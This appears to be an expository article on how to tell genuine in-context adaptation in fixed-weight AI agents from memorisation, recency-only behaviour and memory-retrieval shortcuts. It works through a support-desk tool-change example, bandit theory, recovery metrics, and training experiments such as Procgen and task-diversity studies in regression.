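# Telling in-context adaptation from memorisation, recency-only behaviour and retrieval shortcuts in agent evaluations

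## What an agent's recovery after a change can and cannot show

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as software commands, and receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A fixed-weight agent's weights do not change after training, but the agent can still act differently from one day to the next because its *context* differs. The context is everything the model receives when it chooses an action: recent history, instructions, summaries and stored notes. The stored notes come from a *memory store*, a collection of past episodes, notes or rules kept outside the model. A separate program places a few items from the store into the context.

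Evaluators often change something in an agent's environment partway through a test and record whether performance recovers. An agent may recover through *in-context adaptation*, which is a change in behaviour that comes from evidence in the context about the current situation, with no change to the weights. But it can also recover without working anything out, so recovery alone does not show that the agent adapted in this sense.

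### Four agents and one software update

Suppose an agent handles a support desk's tickets through a tool with three commands. `close` marks a ticket as solved, `hold` sets it aside until the customer replies, and `escalate` passes it to an engineer. After each command the tool prints the ticket's new status, and the agent earns a point if the status is right. Overnight an update swaps the meanings of `close` and `hold`, and nobody tells the agent.

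A period in which the rules stay the same is a *regime*, and the change from one regime to another is a *shift*. A saved note that says "use `close` for solved tickets" is now *stale evidence*, meaning that it was correct in an earlier regime but is wrong in this one. Age alone does not make a note stale. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of fixed-weight agents in changing environments, counts an item of context as valid if the agent decides better with it than without it. By that definition, the same note would become valid again if a later update restored the original meanings, which would give the desk a *recurring regime*.

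Cases like this are common. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored records of tool use become outdated when an interface changes, and notes that developers rarely build in the version tracking that would catch this. ToolQA-D, a benchmark described in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), changes the names and behaviour of tools without informing the agent.

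Four different agents work the desk on a Monday morning when only solved tickets happen to come in. Each types `close` on the first ticket, gets the status "on hold", loses the point, and handles every later ticket correctly.

- The inferring agent compares its command with the status that came back, concludes that `close` now does what `hold` used to do, and tries `hold`. It has never met this change before.
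- The recalling agent met this very swap in training, perhaps in tasks built from a *template*, a fixed pattern whose details vary from task to task. The odd status is enough to identify the template, and the answer comes out of the weights. This is *task memorisation*.
- The reward-following agent drops a command that has just lost a point and repeats whichever command last earned one. The status message plays no part. This is *recency-only behaviour*.
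- The copying agent has a memory store that contains a log from another desk, which received the update a week earlier. A search finds the log because its text nearly matches the current ticket, and the agent copies the command. This is a *retrieval shortcut*.

The four score sheets for Monday are identical. An evaluator should care about the difference because there will be another update.

The next update might make `close` escalate a ticket, `hold` set it aside and `escalate` mark it as solved, with different kinds of ticket now arriving in a mixture. The inferring agent needs to see the results of two commands and can work out the third by elimination. The recalling agent has two sets of meanings to try: the original set, which is wrong for two kinds of ticket, and the set from the first update, which is wrong for all three. The reward-following agent earns a point with `escalate` on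 a solved ticket, types `escalate` again on a ticket that should wait, and keeps failing for as long as the kinds of ticket alternate. The copying agent finds that the log from the first update is still the nearest match and follows it, with no sign that the evidence is out of date.

This second update separates the four agents because it was designed to; which changes separate them in general takes some calculation. Real agents probably mix these behaviours, too. Still, there is evidence for the two general points, that old habits persist and that recovery from one change is a poor guide to the next. In the failures that *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) prints, models go on calling a tool by its old name after the testers have renamed it, whether they learned from worked examples or from rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation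 Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, ran three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world and changed one part of it at a time. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which part changed, and none came out best throughout. (Those algorithms adjust their weights as they go, so the finding concerns the variety of changes and has no direct bearing on the use of context.)

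### In-context reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, usually by adjusting a model's weights. With *in-context reinforcement learning*, a model with fixed weights gets better at a new task as its actions and their results accumulate in its context. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the term to Laskin and colleagues, who used it in 2023. The agent draws its action $a_t$ from a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $o_t$ is the latest observation, $C_t$ is the context and $\theta$ denotes the weights. Only $o_t$ and $C_t$ change during the test.

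If an agent's actions improve as its context grows, the agent is using its context, but it may not be learning the task. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the usual argument for real learning, which is that the weights are fixed and the task is new, so the improvement does not come from memorised policies. But a recalling agent would also improve, because a longer context makes the old task easier to recognise, and so would reward-following and copying agents once the context contains something to follow or copy. Run and Ding set a stricter test, which holds the observation fixed, varies the context, and checks that the action moves in the direction the new context implies and that the outcome improves.

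Language models give a more specific reason for caution. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen model its own earlier attempts at a programming problem or a text-based science task, each with its score, and asked for another attempt. Performance rose clearly above that of a model that sampled answers with no history. The improvement curve barely changed when, in separate runs, they inverted the scores so that the worst attempts had the best ones, made the scores random, or removed them.

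A second experiment used the same five stored attempts in every condition, across six models and two programming benchmarks. Of 360 problem-model pairs, 213 showed no improvement over the no-history baseline. In another 133, the model improved, but random or inverted scores did at least as well as true ones. True scores beat both random and inverted scores in only 14 pairs. The stored attempts did encourage repetition, since the share of the model's programs that reproduced one rose from 16.3% to 34.3% when it could see ten of them.

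The models were small or mid-sized (GPT-5-mini was among them), and a model can judge a program by reading it, regardless of the score beside it. At the support desk, a model can learn what `hold` does this week only from feedback. So this experiment leaves open whether models use feedback after a shift. But it does show that a model whose performance improved as rewards accumulated in the context did not necessarily learn from those rewards.

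### Measures of recovery

*When Context Sticks* (2026) contains a very simple recovery curve. A model receives example points from a linear function, then points from a quadratic one in the same context. Its error falls as quadratic points arrive, quickly at first and then more slowly, while the earlier linear points bias its answers.

Researchers commonly use three measures for curves like this. Here $J_t$ is the agent's score at step $t$, $J^\star_t$ is the score of an ideal policy that always knows the current regime, and $\tau$ is the step when the shift occurs.

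*Post-shift return* is the total score over the $K$ steps that begin at the shift, $\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} J_{\tau+k}$.

*Recovery time* is the number of steps until the agent's average over a short window of length $w$ reaches a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the ideal policy's average:

$$T_{\rm rec} = \min\Big\{k \ge 0 : \tfrac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} J_{\tau+k+i} \;\ge\; \alpha\,\tfrac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} J^\star_{\tau+k+i}\Big\}$$

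*Dynamic regret* is an agent's total shortfall against a comparator that switches to the best policy at every shift. Its simplest form is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(J^\star_t - J_t)$ over a run of $T$ steps.

The average over a whole run can hide whether an agent adapted to a change. In a run of 100 solved tickets with one shift after the 80th, a rigid agent and a flexible agent can both score 80%. The rigid agent gets the first 80 right and the last 20 wrong. The flexible agent gets 64 of the first 80 right, misses the four tickets after the shift, and gets the remaining 16 right.

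| Measure | Rigid agent | Flexible agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the whole run | 80% | 80% |
| Post-shift return (20 tickets) | 0 | 16 |
| Recovery time ($\alpha = 0.9$, $w = 5$) | never | 4 tickets |
| Regret against the best single rule | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic regret | 20 | 20 |

The fourth row shows why the comparator should change with the regime. The best single rule for the run is "always type `close`", which also fails on the last 20 tickets, so the rigid agent has no regret against it. Dynamic regret counts the rigid agent's 20 failures, but its total is the same for both agents because they fall equally far short of the same ideal score. The difference appears only in a plot of regret over time. The rigid agent's regret stays at zero for 80 tickets and then climbs with every one, while the flexible agent's rises gradually to 20 and stays there. Run and Ding call dynamic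 regret "often more diagnostic" than average return, and they also ask for the full curve.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*. They ran 20 models through sequences of 16 to 32 tasks in 18 simulated applications, with unannounced changes, and let the agents keep notes between tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 73.97 out of 100 over whole sequences, but 39.10 on the first task that each change affected. GPT-5.5 had a higher overall average than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B (66.23 against 62.48) but a lower score on the first tasks affected by a change (30.29 against 38.21), a reversal that the overall averages don't reveal. The eight-point gap could be partly luck, since there were 26changes in total and one run per model in each application, and the tasks at a change may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the change.

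A good task score right after a shift doesn't show what the agent has saved. Huang and colleagues give the example of a delivery directory that moves while the delivery policy stays the same. One agent finds the new directory and finishes the task but leaves the old path in its notes. Another corrects the path but deletes part of the policy. Both can receive the same task score as an agent that updates its notes properly. The benchmark therefore has a separate measure, *recovery timeliness*, which records how soon the notes contain every required correction and all the still-valid information the agent had correct before the shift. The score is 70 if this happens at the fourth task of a ten-task window, and zero if it never happens within the window. A stricter measure counts only the corrections in the notes immediately after the first affected task, and no model exceeded 37.63% on it.

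None of these measures distinguishes the four agents at the support desk. On Monday all four had a recovery time of one ticket, the same post-shift return and the same regret curve.

### Three shortcuts and five proposed countermeasures

Run and Ding name three shortcuts that an evaluation of adaptation should rule out: memorising task identities or templates, following the last few rewards, and drawing on a memory store that contains near-duplicates of the test tasks. These are the behaviours of the three agents that inferred nothing. Run and Ding add that a language-model agent may also succeed just by following instructions. An announced change mostly tests instruction-following. If the evaluator clears the context when the change happens, the agent never has to choose between old and new evidence.

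The survey lists five countermeasures to the shortcuts. It ties only one of them to a particular shortcut: it includes tests with recurring regimes because recency alone is not enough to pass them. At the support desk, the countermeasures would work roughly like this.

- *Held-out generators.* A generator is a program that produces many tasks of one family by varying parameters. It is held out if the whole family stays out of training and out of the memory store. An update from such a family leaves the recalling agent with nothing to recall and the copying agent with nothing close enough to copy. The reward-following agent needs no prior knowledge and can still pass.
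- *Changed task order.* This defeats an agent that has learned the sequence of tasks, though not one that recognises each task separately.
- *Unseen shift schedules.* The agent cannot have learned when to expect a change. It may still recognise the change when it comes.
- *Insertion of stale memories.* The evaluator plants convincing but outdated notes where the agent will find them. This catches the copying agent. The reward-following agent ignores the notes and recovers exactly as fast as it would without them.
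- *Recurring regimes.* The original meanings come back after a long interval. An agent that uses the older part of its context can resume its old behaviour at the first sign of them, whereas the reward-following agent has to start again. The copying agent passes if its store holds a log from the first regime.

Each countermeasure leaves at least one shortcut open, so an evaluator has to apply several to the same agent. The survey partly does this by recommending that every test of a memory mechanism include one case where the agent should discard old context and one where it should recover it. The list also omits the most direct check for copying, which is to search the memory store for near-copies of the test tasks.

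All five are proposals. Run and Ding report no experiments of their own, so the survey contains no measurements of how often agents take these shortcuts or how reliably the countermeasures expose them. Most of the environments it recommends already exist, but someone would first have to add the shifts to them.

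## What theory says can be told apart

An evaluator can do part of the work of separating the four agents at the support desk without an experiment. They can write each explanation of a recovery as a rule that turns a context into an action, then calculate where the rules give different actions. If two rules give the same actions on some shift, running that shift more often will not separate them.

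The simplest setting for such calculations is a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, with its own probability of giving 1, and the agent sees only the result of the arm it chose. Bandits leave out most of what makes a software task hard, but if a shortcut can be mistaken for inference in a problem this small, a richer environment will not necessarily reveal it.

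### Fast recovery with one step of memory

Suppose arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2, and these probabilities later swap. The reward-following agent from the support desk repeats its choice after a win and switches arms after a loss. Robbins proposed this rule, *win-stay lose-shift*, as an early bandit algorithm, according to *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024). The rule requires remembering only the last action and its reward.

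On the better arm, the agent wins with probability 0.8 and stays. On the worse arm, it loses with probability 0.8 and leaves. Either way, it chooses the better arm at the next step with probability 0.8. Its average reward per step is therefore

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68,$$

against 0.8 for an agent that always knows the better arm and 0.5 for a coin toss. At the first step after the swap, the agent is probably on the arm that has just gone bad, and its expected reward drops to 0.32. One step later it is choosing the better arm 80% of the time and earning 0.68 again.

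For comparison, another agent uses its whole history. It knows that one arm wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, but not which, and it does not expect a swap. A win on arm 1 or a loss on arm 2 counts as a vote for arm 1 and multiplies the odds that arm 1 is better by four. Any other result counts as a vote against arm 1 and divides those odds by four. Both arms are equally informative, so exploring has no extra value and the agent should choose the arm that is more likely to be better. *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (2022) analyses a player of this kind. If arm 1 is better for the first 100 steps, it gets 80 votes for and 20 against on average, a lead of 60. After the swap, the lead shrinks by an average of 0.6 votes per step, so the agent stays on the wrong arm for about 100 steps.

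So fast recovery does not prove inference over a longer history. In this problem, recovery within one step suggests the opposite.

Once a regime has lasted a while, the whole-history agent almost always chooses the better arm, while win-stay lose-shift still misses it one time in five. An evaluator knows which arm is better and can tell the agents apart by counting correct choices. Win-stay lose-shift makes ten correct choices in a row with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and twenty in a row with probability about 1%.

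Win-stay lose-shift and many optimal rules also differ in how they respond to a loss. Both repeat a choice after a win, so that behaviour does little to tell them apart. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of the stationary version of the problem, calls this the "stay-with-a-winner" property. According to the survey, these optimal rules do not leave an arm after one failure if that arm looks much better than the other. Win-stay lose-shift leaves after every loss, so the two can be told apart by the choice that follows a loss after a long run of wins.

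Other losses can be much less informative. The survey describes a rule that chooses the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with more successes. Under certain conditions, optimal play reduces to this rule for a very patient agent. If the arms start level, the agent leaves the first arm when it fails and stays on the second until that fails too. Up to this point it behaves exactly like win-stay lose-shift. With one failure on each arm, the rules can now differ, because the agent stays on the second arm if it has had more successes, whereas win-stay lose-shift returns to the first. Tests on language models have to identify the choices where the rules differ.

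### When recent rewards are the right guide

A recency-only choice is sometimes the best one available. Suppose the two arms swap with probability $h$ at every step, and an ideal agent knows $h$. It counts votes as before, but after each result it also allows for the possibility that a swap has just happened. If $b$ is its probability that arm 1 is better, allowing for a swap changes this to

$$b' = (1-h)\,b + h\,(1-b).$$

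This puts a ceiling on the agent's confidence, however many wins it has had. A loss divides the odds by four, so a single loss always changes the agent's mind if the ceiling is at most 4 to 1, or $b' = 0.8$. The ceiling is exactly 0.8 when the swap rate is $h = 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

For swap rates from 0.16 up to 0.5, where regimes last about six steps or fewer on average, win-stay lose-shift is optimal inference, and no test of behaviour in that environment could tell the two apart. If swaps come once in a hundred steps, the ideal agent that has had a long run of wins stays through two losses in a row and leaves after the third. Regimes in a test of adaptation therefore need to be long relative to the noise in the rewards.

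Practical algorithms do not know the swap rate, and the simplest ones limit how far back they look. Many of them start from the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, which adds to each arm's average reward a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often, and chooses the arm with the highest total. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two versions for changing environments. The *sliding-window* version computes averages and bonuses from the last $W$ steps only. The *discounted* version keeps everything but multiplies the weight of each result by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 at every further step, so that arm $i$ has the average

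$$\bar X_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} \gamma^{\,t-s} X_s \mathbb{1}[a_s = i]}{\sum_{s \le t} \gamma^{\,t-s}\mathbb{1}[a_s = i]},$$

where $X_s$ is the reward at step $s$ and $a_s$ the arm chosen.

How much history an agent should keep depends on how often the environment changes. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $S$ shifts in $T$ steps, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of about the last $2\sqrt{T \log T / S}$ steps. This formula minimises an upper limit on the number of wrong choices, and using it requires knowing $S$ in advance. With 10,000 steps, the window is about 430 steps for two shifts and 86 for fifty. With no shifts, the best window is the whole history, and the method becomes standard UCB. Recency-only behaviour is therefore one end of a scale, with using the whole history at the other.

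Garivier and Moulines also simulated a choice between three arms, one of which changed twice. Arm 1 gave a reward with probability 0.5 throughout, and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Arm 3 started at 0.4, rose to 0.9 at step 3,000, and fell back to 0.4 at step 5,000. Standard UCB, which weights all of its history equally, reacted very fast to the rise because it had tried arm 3 so seldom that the arm's exploration bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to arm 1. An agent that chose arm 3 throughout the good period and kept choosing it afterwards would still have an average of about 0.54 for it at step 10,000, above arm 1's 0.5. The sliding-window and discounted versions wasted much less time on the two changes. Anyone who stopped the test after the first shift would have concluded that standard UCB adapts quickly.

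An agent that never recovers from a change may still be interpreting its evidence correctly. If an arm improves while the agent is choosing another, the agent gets no evidence of the change until it tries that arm again. Garivier and Moulines proved that the less a policy explores while nothing changes, the longer it can miss a change when one comes. Standard UCB tries inferior arms so rarely that, for some changes, its total shortfall in reward over $T$ steps grows at least as fast as $T/\log T$, which is nearly proportional to the length of the run.

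### Change-point detection

An agent can keep all its observations until it detects a shift and then start afresh, rather than forgetting at a steady rate. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017) combined UCB with change detectors, including CUSUM (cumulative sum), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. CUSUM adds up the evidence for a change, never lets the sum fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

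In the two-arm example, this reduces to a count. The agent adds 1 for a loss and subtracts 1 for a win, but never lets the count fall below zero. When the count reaches the threshold, the agent switches arms and resets the count.

| Threshold | Average steps to leave a bad arm | Average steps before leaving a good arm by mistake | Average reward in a long regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.68 |
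| 2 | 2.8 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 135 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 560 | 0.79 |

With a threshold of 1, the detector is the win-stay lose-shift rule. Raising the threshold to 3 makes recovery about three steps slower and mistaken exits 27 times less frequent. An evaluator can therefore learn more from how often an agent leaves a good arm than from how fast it recovers. An agent that recovers in four or five steps and almost never leaves a good arm must be combining several results. If it recovers in one step but leaves a good arm every fifth step, it could be using only the latest result.

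This version of CUSUM needs the payout probabilities before and after the change, so *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) rejects CUSUM for bandits and instead compares running averages within a sliding window. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (2019) uses a likelihood-ratio test whose only setting is the confidence level. The 2019 paper counts two settings for the sliding-window detector and three for the CUSUM method of Liu and colleagues, which also requires the size of the smallest change. These are all assumptions about what changes look like. A trained model that detects shifts has such assumptions somewhere in its weights, and testing it on shifts that resemble those in training will not reveal them.

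### An agent that knows only two tasks

The whole-history agent considered only two possibilities, task A (arms paying 0.8 and 0.2) and task B (0.2 and 0.8). Suppose it was trained only on these tasks and now meets one where arm 1 pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.9. The agent is *misspecified*, the term *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) uses for an agent whose set of possibilities leaves out the truth.

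Say the agent has chosen arm 1 a hundred times and won 70. The log-likelihoods of those results under its two tasks are

$$\text{A: } 70\ln 0.8 + 30 \ln 0.2 \approx -63.9, \qquad \text{B: } 70 \ln 0.2 + 30 \ln 0.8 \approx -119.4.$$

The difference of 55.5 corresponds to odds of about $10^{24}$ to 1 for task A. Under task A, arm 2 yields only 0.2, so the agent expects only to lose reward by trying it. Each further choice of arm 1 adds 0.55 to the difference on average, so the agent becomes more certain of task A the longer it stays on the worse arm.

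The agent could also have settled on arm 2, depending on the first few results. A win there is a vote for task B, and with a payout of 0.9 those votes accumulate even faster. If the agent starts with no preference and tosses a coin whenever the votes are level, it ends up on the worse arm in exactly 30% of runs. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, when a learner of this kind has two actions, the share of each action converges to a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, the learner acts optimally given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the results of its own actions as well as any it can hold. Settling on either arm meets this definition, which does not favour the arm that pays more.

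Bayes' rule only compares the possibilities on the list, and task A fits the 70 wins far better than task B does. A check of overall fit could well flag that 70 is 2.5 standard deviations below the 80 wins that task A predicts.

Average scores hide the problem. Win-stay lose-shift spends three quarters of its time on arm 2 here and earns 0.85 per step, while the two-task agent, once it has settled, earns 0.84 averaged over many runs. Single runs look very different, because win-stay lose-shift averages about 0.85 in each run, while the two-task agent earns 0.9 in some runs and 0.7 in the rest.

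### Is inference over known tasks memorisation?

This agent is optimal on its two training tasks. Its behaviour fits the definitions of both in-context adaptation and task memorisation, because it uses evidence in the context to choose between answers learned in training. People who study such agents disagree about which description matters more.

One reason to call it inference is that this is how theorists define ideal learning across a known set of tasks. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the ideal predictor as a mixture of one predictor per task, each weighted by

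$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{context}) \propto P(\text{context} \mid \text{task})\,P(\text{task}).$$

A network trained on many tasks approximates this mixture through its activations alone, and the paper calls the result in-context learning. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already argued that such training builds Bayesian updating into the way a network's memory changes from step to step. Run and Ding also interpret many in-context reinforcement learning systems as approximations to a policy weighted by the probability of each task.

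There is evidence that small networks do this. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. Mikulik and colleagues also learned a mapping from the internal states of one agent to those of the other, and the mapped states produced similar outputs. The match between states is weak evidence on its own, because untrained networks often scored about as well on it. In one of the bandits, the payout probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so nearly every pair of arms in a test was new and the network could not rely on recalling memorised answers.

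The two-task agent does have one, and here the case for calling it memorisation is strong. The agent uses the context only to choose between two stored answers. When neither answer applies, it still picks one and grows more confident in it. The recalling agent at the support desk does much the same.

The agent with two tasks and the agent with a uniform prior follow the same procedure, although "memorisation" seems to describe only the first. They differ in degree, by how much of the world their priors cover. An evaluator therefore can't tell them apart by switching between training tasks, but can do so with tasks outside the training set, provided the evaluator knows what that set contained. An agent with a broad prior estimates each arm's payout directly, so it can handle arms with payouts of 0.7 and 0.9 as an ordinary case, even if an unlucky start sometimes leads it to stop exploring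 too soon. Experiments with known training sets go further by checking whether a trained model's predictions are closer to those of a memorising or a generalising predictor.

### When an old regime returns

Run and Ding propose a test with recurring regimes, but whether recency alone can pass it depends on the number of arms. With only two, an agent that remembers nothing finds the old arm as soon as it leaves the current one. In a second simulation by Garivier and Moulines, one arm's payout rose and fell in smooth cycles while the other's stayed at 0.5. The sliding-window and discounted rules followed the changes without learning that they were cyclical.

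Now take ten arms, of which one always pays and the rest never do. Arm 3 pays in the first regime and arm 7 in the second, and then arm 3 pays again. Arm 7 fails once, which tells every agent that something has changed. An agent that searches the other nine in random order, without repeating any, is equally likely to find the right one on any try from the first to the ninth. On average it takes

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 9}{9} = 5 \text{ tries.}$$

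An agent that remembers the first regime and goes back to arm 3 takes one. (Even five tries requires some memory. An agent that remembers only its last failure will sometimes repeat earlier ones, and it takes nine tries on average.)

A single quick return proves little, because a random search succeeds on the first try one time in nine, and does so twice in a row one time in 81. The position of the old arm also matters. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* models players who move to the next action in a fixed order after a loss. Such a player would appear to have a perfect memory if arm 3 came right after arm 7 in that order, so the evaluator should choose the arms at random for each run.

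A matched control makes the result much clearer. In half the runs, the third regime rewards an arm that has never been rewarded before. A searching agent still takes five tries on average, while an agent that checks arm 3 first wastes one try and then searches the remaining eight arms, for an average of 5.5. An agent with memory therefore takes 4.5 more tries in new regimes than in returning ones, and an agent without memory shows no difference. Because checking the old arm first adds half a try in new regimes, it lowers the overall average only if the old regime returns more than one time in nine.

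As in the support desk example, an agent that copies from a log of the first regime does just as well, and chooses arm 3 immediately.

### Which comparison separates which explanations

Run and Ding recommend running the same frozen model with different amounts of context. Performance with no context shows how much of the score comes from fixed behaviour. A recent-only context shows whether older memory helps or hurts, and a full history shows whether the choice of past context matters. With a *known change-point*, the evaluator removes everything from before the shift to measure how much the score would gain from discarding old context at the right time.

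The two-arm example illustrates how far apart these baselines can be. Suppose the arms swap after 100 steps, and an ideal user of each kind of context plays 100 more steps.

| Context | Rule | Average wrong choices in the 100 steps after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Toss a coin | 50 |
| Recent only | Win-stay lose-shift | 21 |
| Full history | Choose the arm with more votes, expect no swap | about 93 |
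| Known change-point | Choose the arm with more votes since the swap | 1.4 |

The voting rule does worse with the full history than with no context, but it is nearly perfect once the old votes are removed. If a real model showed this pattern, its problem would be detecting the shift or managing its context, not inference. Run and Ding draw the same conclusion from a large gap between known and self-detected change-points. A model that does equally well with recent-only and full contexts is harder to interpret, because it may be ignoring the older context or may not need it for that shift.

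Shuffling the order of the history, which Run and Ding also suggest, is a further check. If payouts never change, an optimal agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each arm, as Mikulik and colleagues point out, so shuffling should not affect its choice. It does affect agents that favour recent results, whether out of habit or because they rightly allow for changes in payouts.

Run and Ding's benchmark blueprint lists seven kinds of test and the shortcut each should rule out, and it lists the baselines separately. The following comparisons combine the two lists, interpreted in light of the three examples.

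| Type of test | Most useful baseline | Explanations it separates | Explanations still standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward switch: same observations, new rewards | No context | A fixed response to familiar observations, from any use of feedback | Recency-only behaviour; recall, if the switch was in training |
| Dynamics drift: same rewards, actions have new consequences | Full history | Repeating old successful sequences, from updating on outcomes | A sliding window of suitable length |
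| Action remapping: same goal, commands change meaning | Known change-point | Treating commands as fixed, from relearning them | Recall of a remapping seen in training; recency-only behaviour, if one command is always right |
| Recurrence of a hidden regime | Recent only | Recency-only behaviour, from use of older evidence, if there are many alternatives | Copying from a memory store; recall of a trained sequence |
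| Insertion of stale memories | Known change-point | Trusting whatever is in the context, from weighing it | Recency-only behaviour, which ignores the inserted items |
| Delayed feedback: the shift shows only in later outcomes | Recent only | Matching the latest rewards, from keeping several possibilities open | Recall, if the delay pattern was in training |
| Stream of generated tasks with scheduled changes | No context | Fitting a few hand-written shifts, from coping with many | Inference over known tasks, if the generator was in training |

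Task memorisation remains a possible explanation in most rows of the table if training included the shift. Evaluators can choose a shift that rules this out only if they know what was in the training data. Similarly, a copying agent passes every test in the table if its memory store holds a correct solution to the new regime.

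## Training experiments in which the set of training tasks is known

If researchers train a model from scratch on tasks they chose, they know exactly what it was trained on. They can then work out what a model that had memorised those tasks would do, and compare that with what their model does.

### Replayed games and generated levels

In the 2010s, many researchers measured the progress of game-playing agents on Atari 2600 games, which they ran in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. The emulator was originally deterministic, so the same key presses from the start always produced the same game. An algorithm called the Brute exploited this by searching for a high-scoring sequence of key presses and replaying it without looking at the screen. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested the Brute with an emulator that, one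 time in four, ignored the new key press and repeated the previous one. The Brute's scores fell steeply, because a single repeat puts the rest of the sequence out of step with the game.

Random repeats expose blind replay, but an agent that watches the screen can still memorise individual levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did far better on familiar levels than on new ones. Agents needed roughly 500 to 1,000 training levels to cope with new levels, and as many as 10,000 to do as well on them as on familiar ones. In a variant where the training levels always came in the same order, agents mastered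 the first several levels of most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

A Procgen agent can use one fixed policy that responds to what is on the screen, so it can play a new level without adapting. To test whether a model learns a task from its context, researchers need tasks that look alike until the model has seen some results.

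### From averaging stored tasks to solving new ones

Linear regression meets this requirement and is simple enough for exact calculation. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The model receives up to 16 examples, each with an input $x$ and a target $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and predicts each target from the examples before it. The inputs have the same distribution in every task, so only the targets carry information about $w$.

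The researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a normal distribution. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, on fresh examples of those $M$ tasks and no others. They then fixed the weights and tested it on the same $M$ tasks and on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

The best possible predictor for the training tasks is a weighted average of the $M$ stored vectors. Each vector's weight depends on how well it fits the examples so far:

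$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $E_i$ is the total squared error that vector $i$ would have made. This is the *memorising predictor*. The best predictor for new tasks is *ridge regression*, which estimates the vector directly from the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

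$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs, and $y$ lists the targets. This is the *generalising predictor* for the regression problem, and it stores no tasks.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the memorising predictor and ridge regression can differ. Suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has slope 1.5. The model receives ten examples, all with $x = 1$, and the noise happens to cancel, so the targets add up to 15. The memorising predictor assigns odds of about $10^{17}$ to 1 to slope 1 over slope 3, and it predicts 1.00. Ridge regression predicts $15/10.25 \approx 1.46$. Like the two-task bandit agent, the memorising predictor becomes almost certain of a wrong answer because it is closer to the truth than the only alternative.

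With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed the memorising predictor's, and it did very well on the tasks it had seen but poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its error on new tasks fell well below the memorising predictor's and approached that of ridge regression. On the training tasks, it then did slightly worse than the memorising predictor.

This change in accuracy was gradual, but Raventós and colleagues found a sharper boundary by giving the model more training on the same set of tasks. Below a certain number of tasks, the extra training encouraged memorisation and moved the model's predictions away from ridge regression, while above that number it moved them closer. They call this number the *task-diversity threshold*. It lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for a transformer with eight layers, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one with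 four layers.

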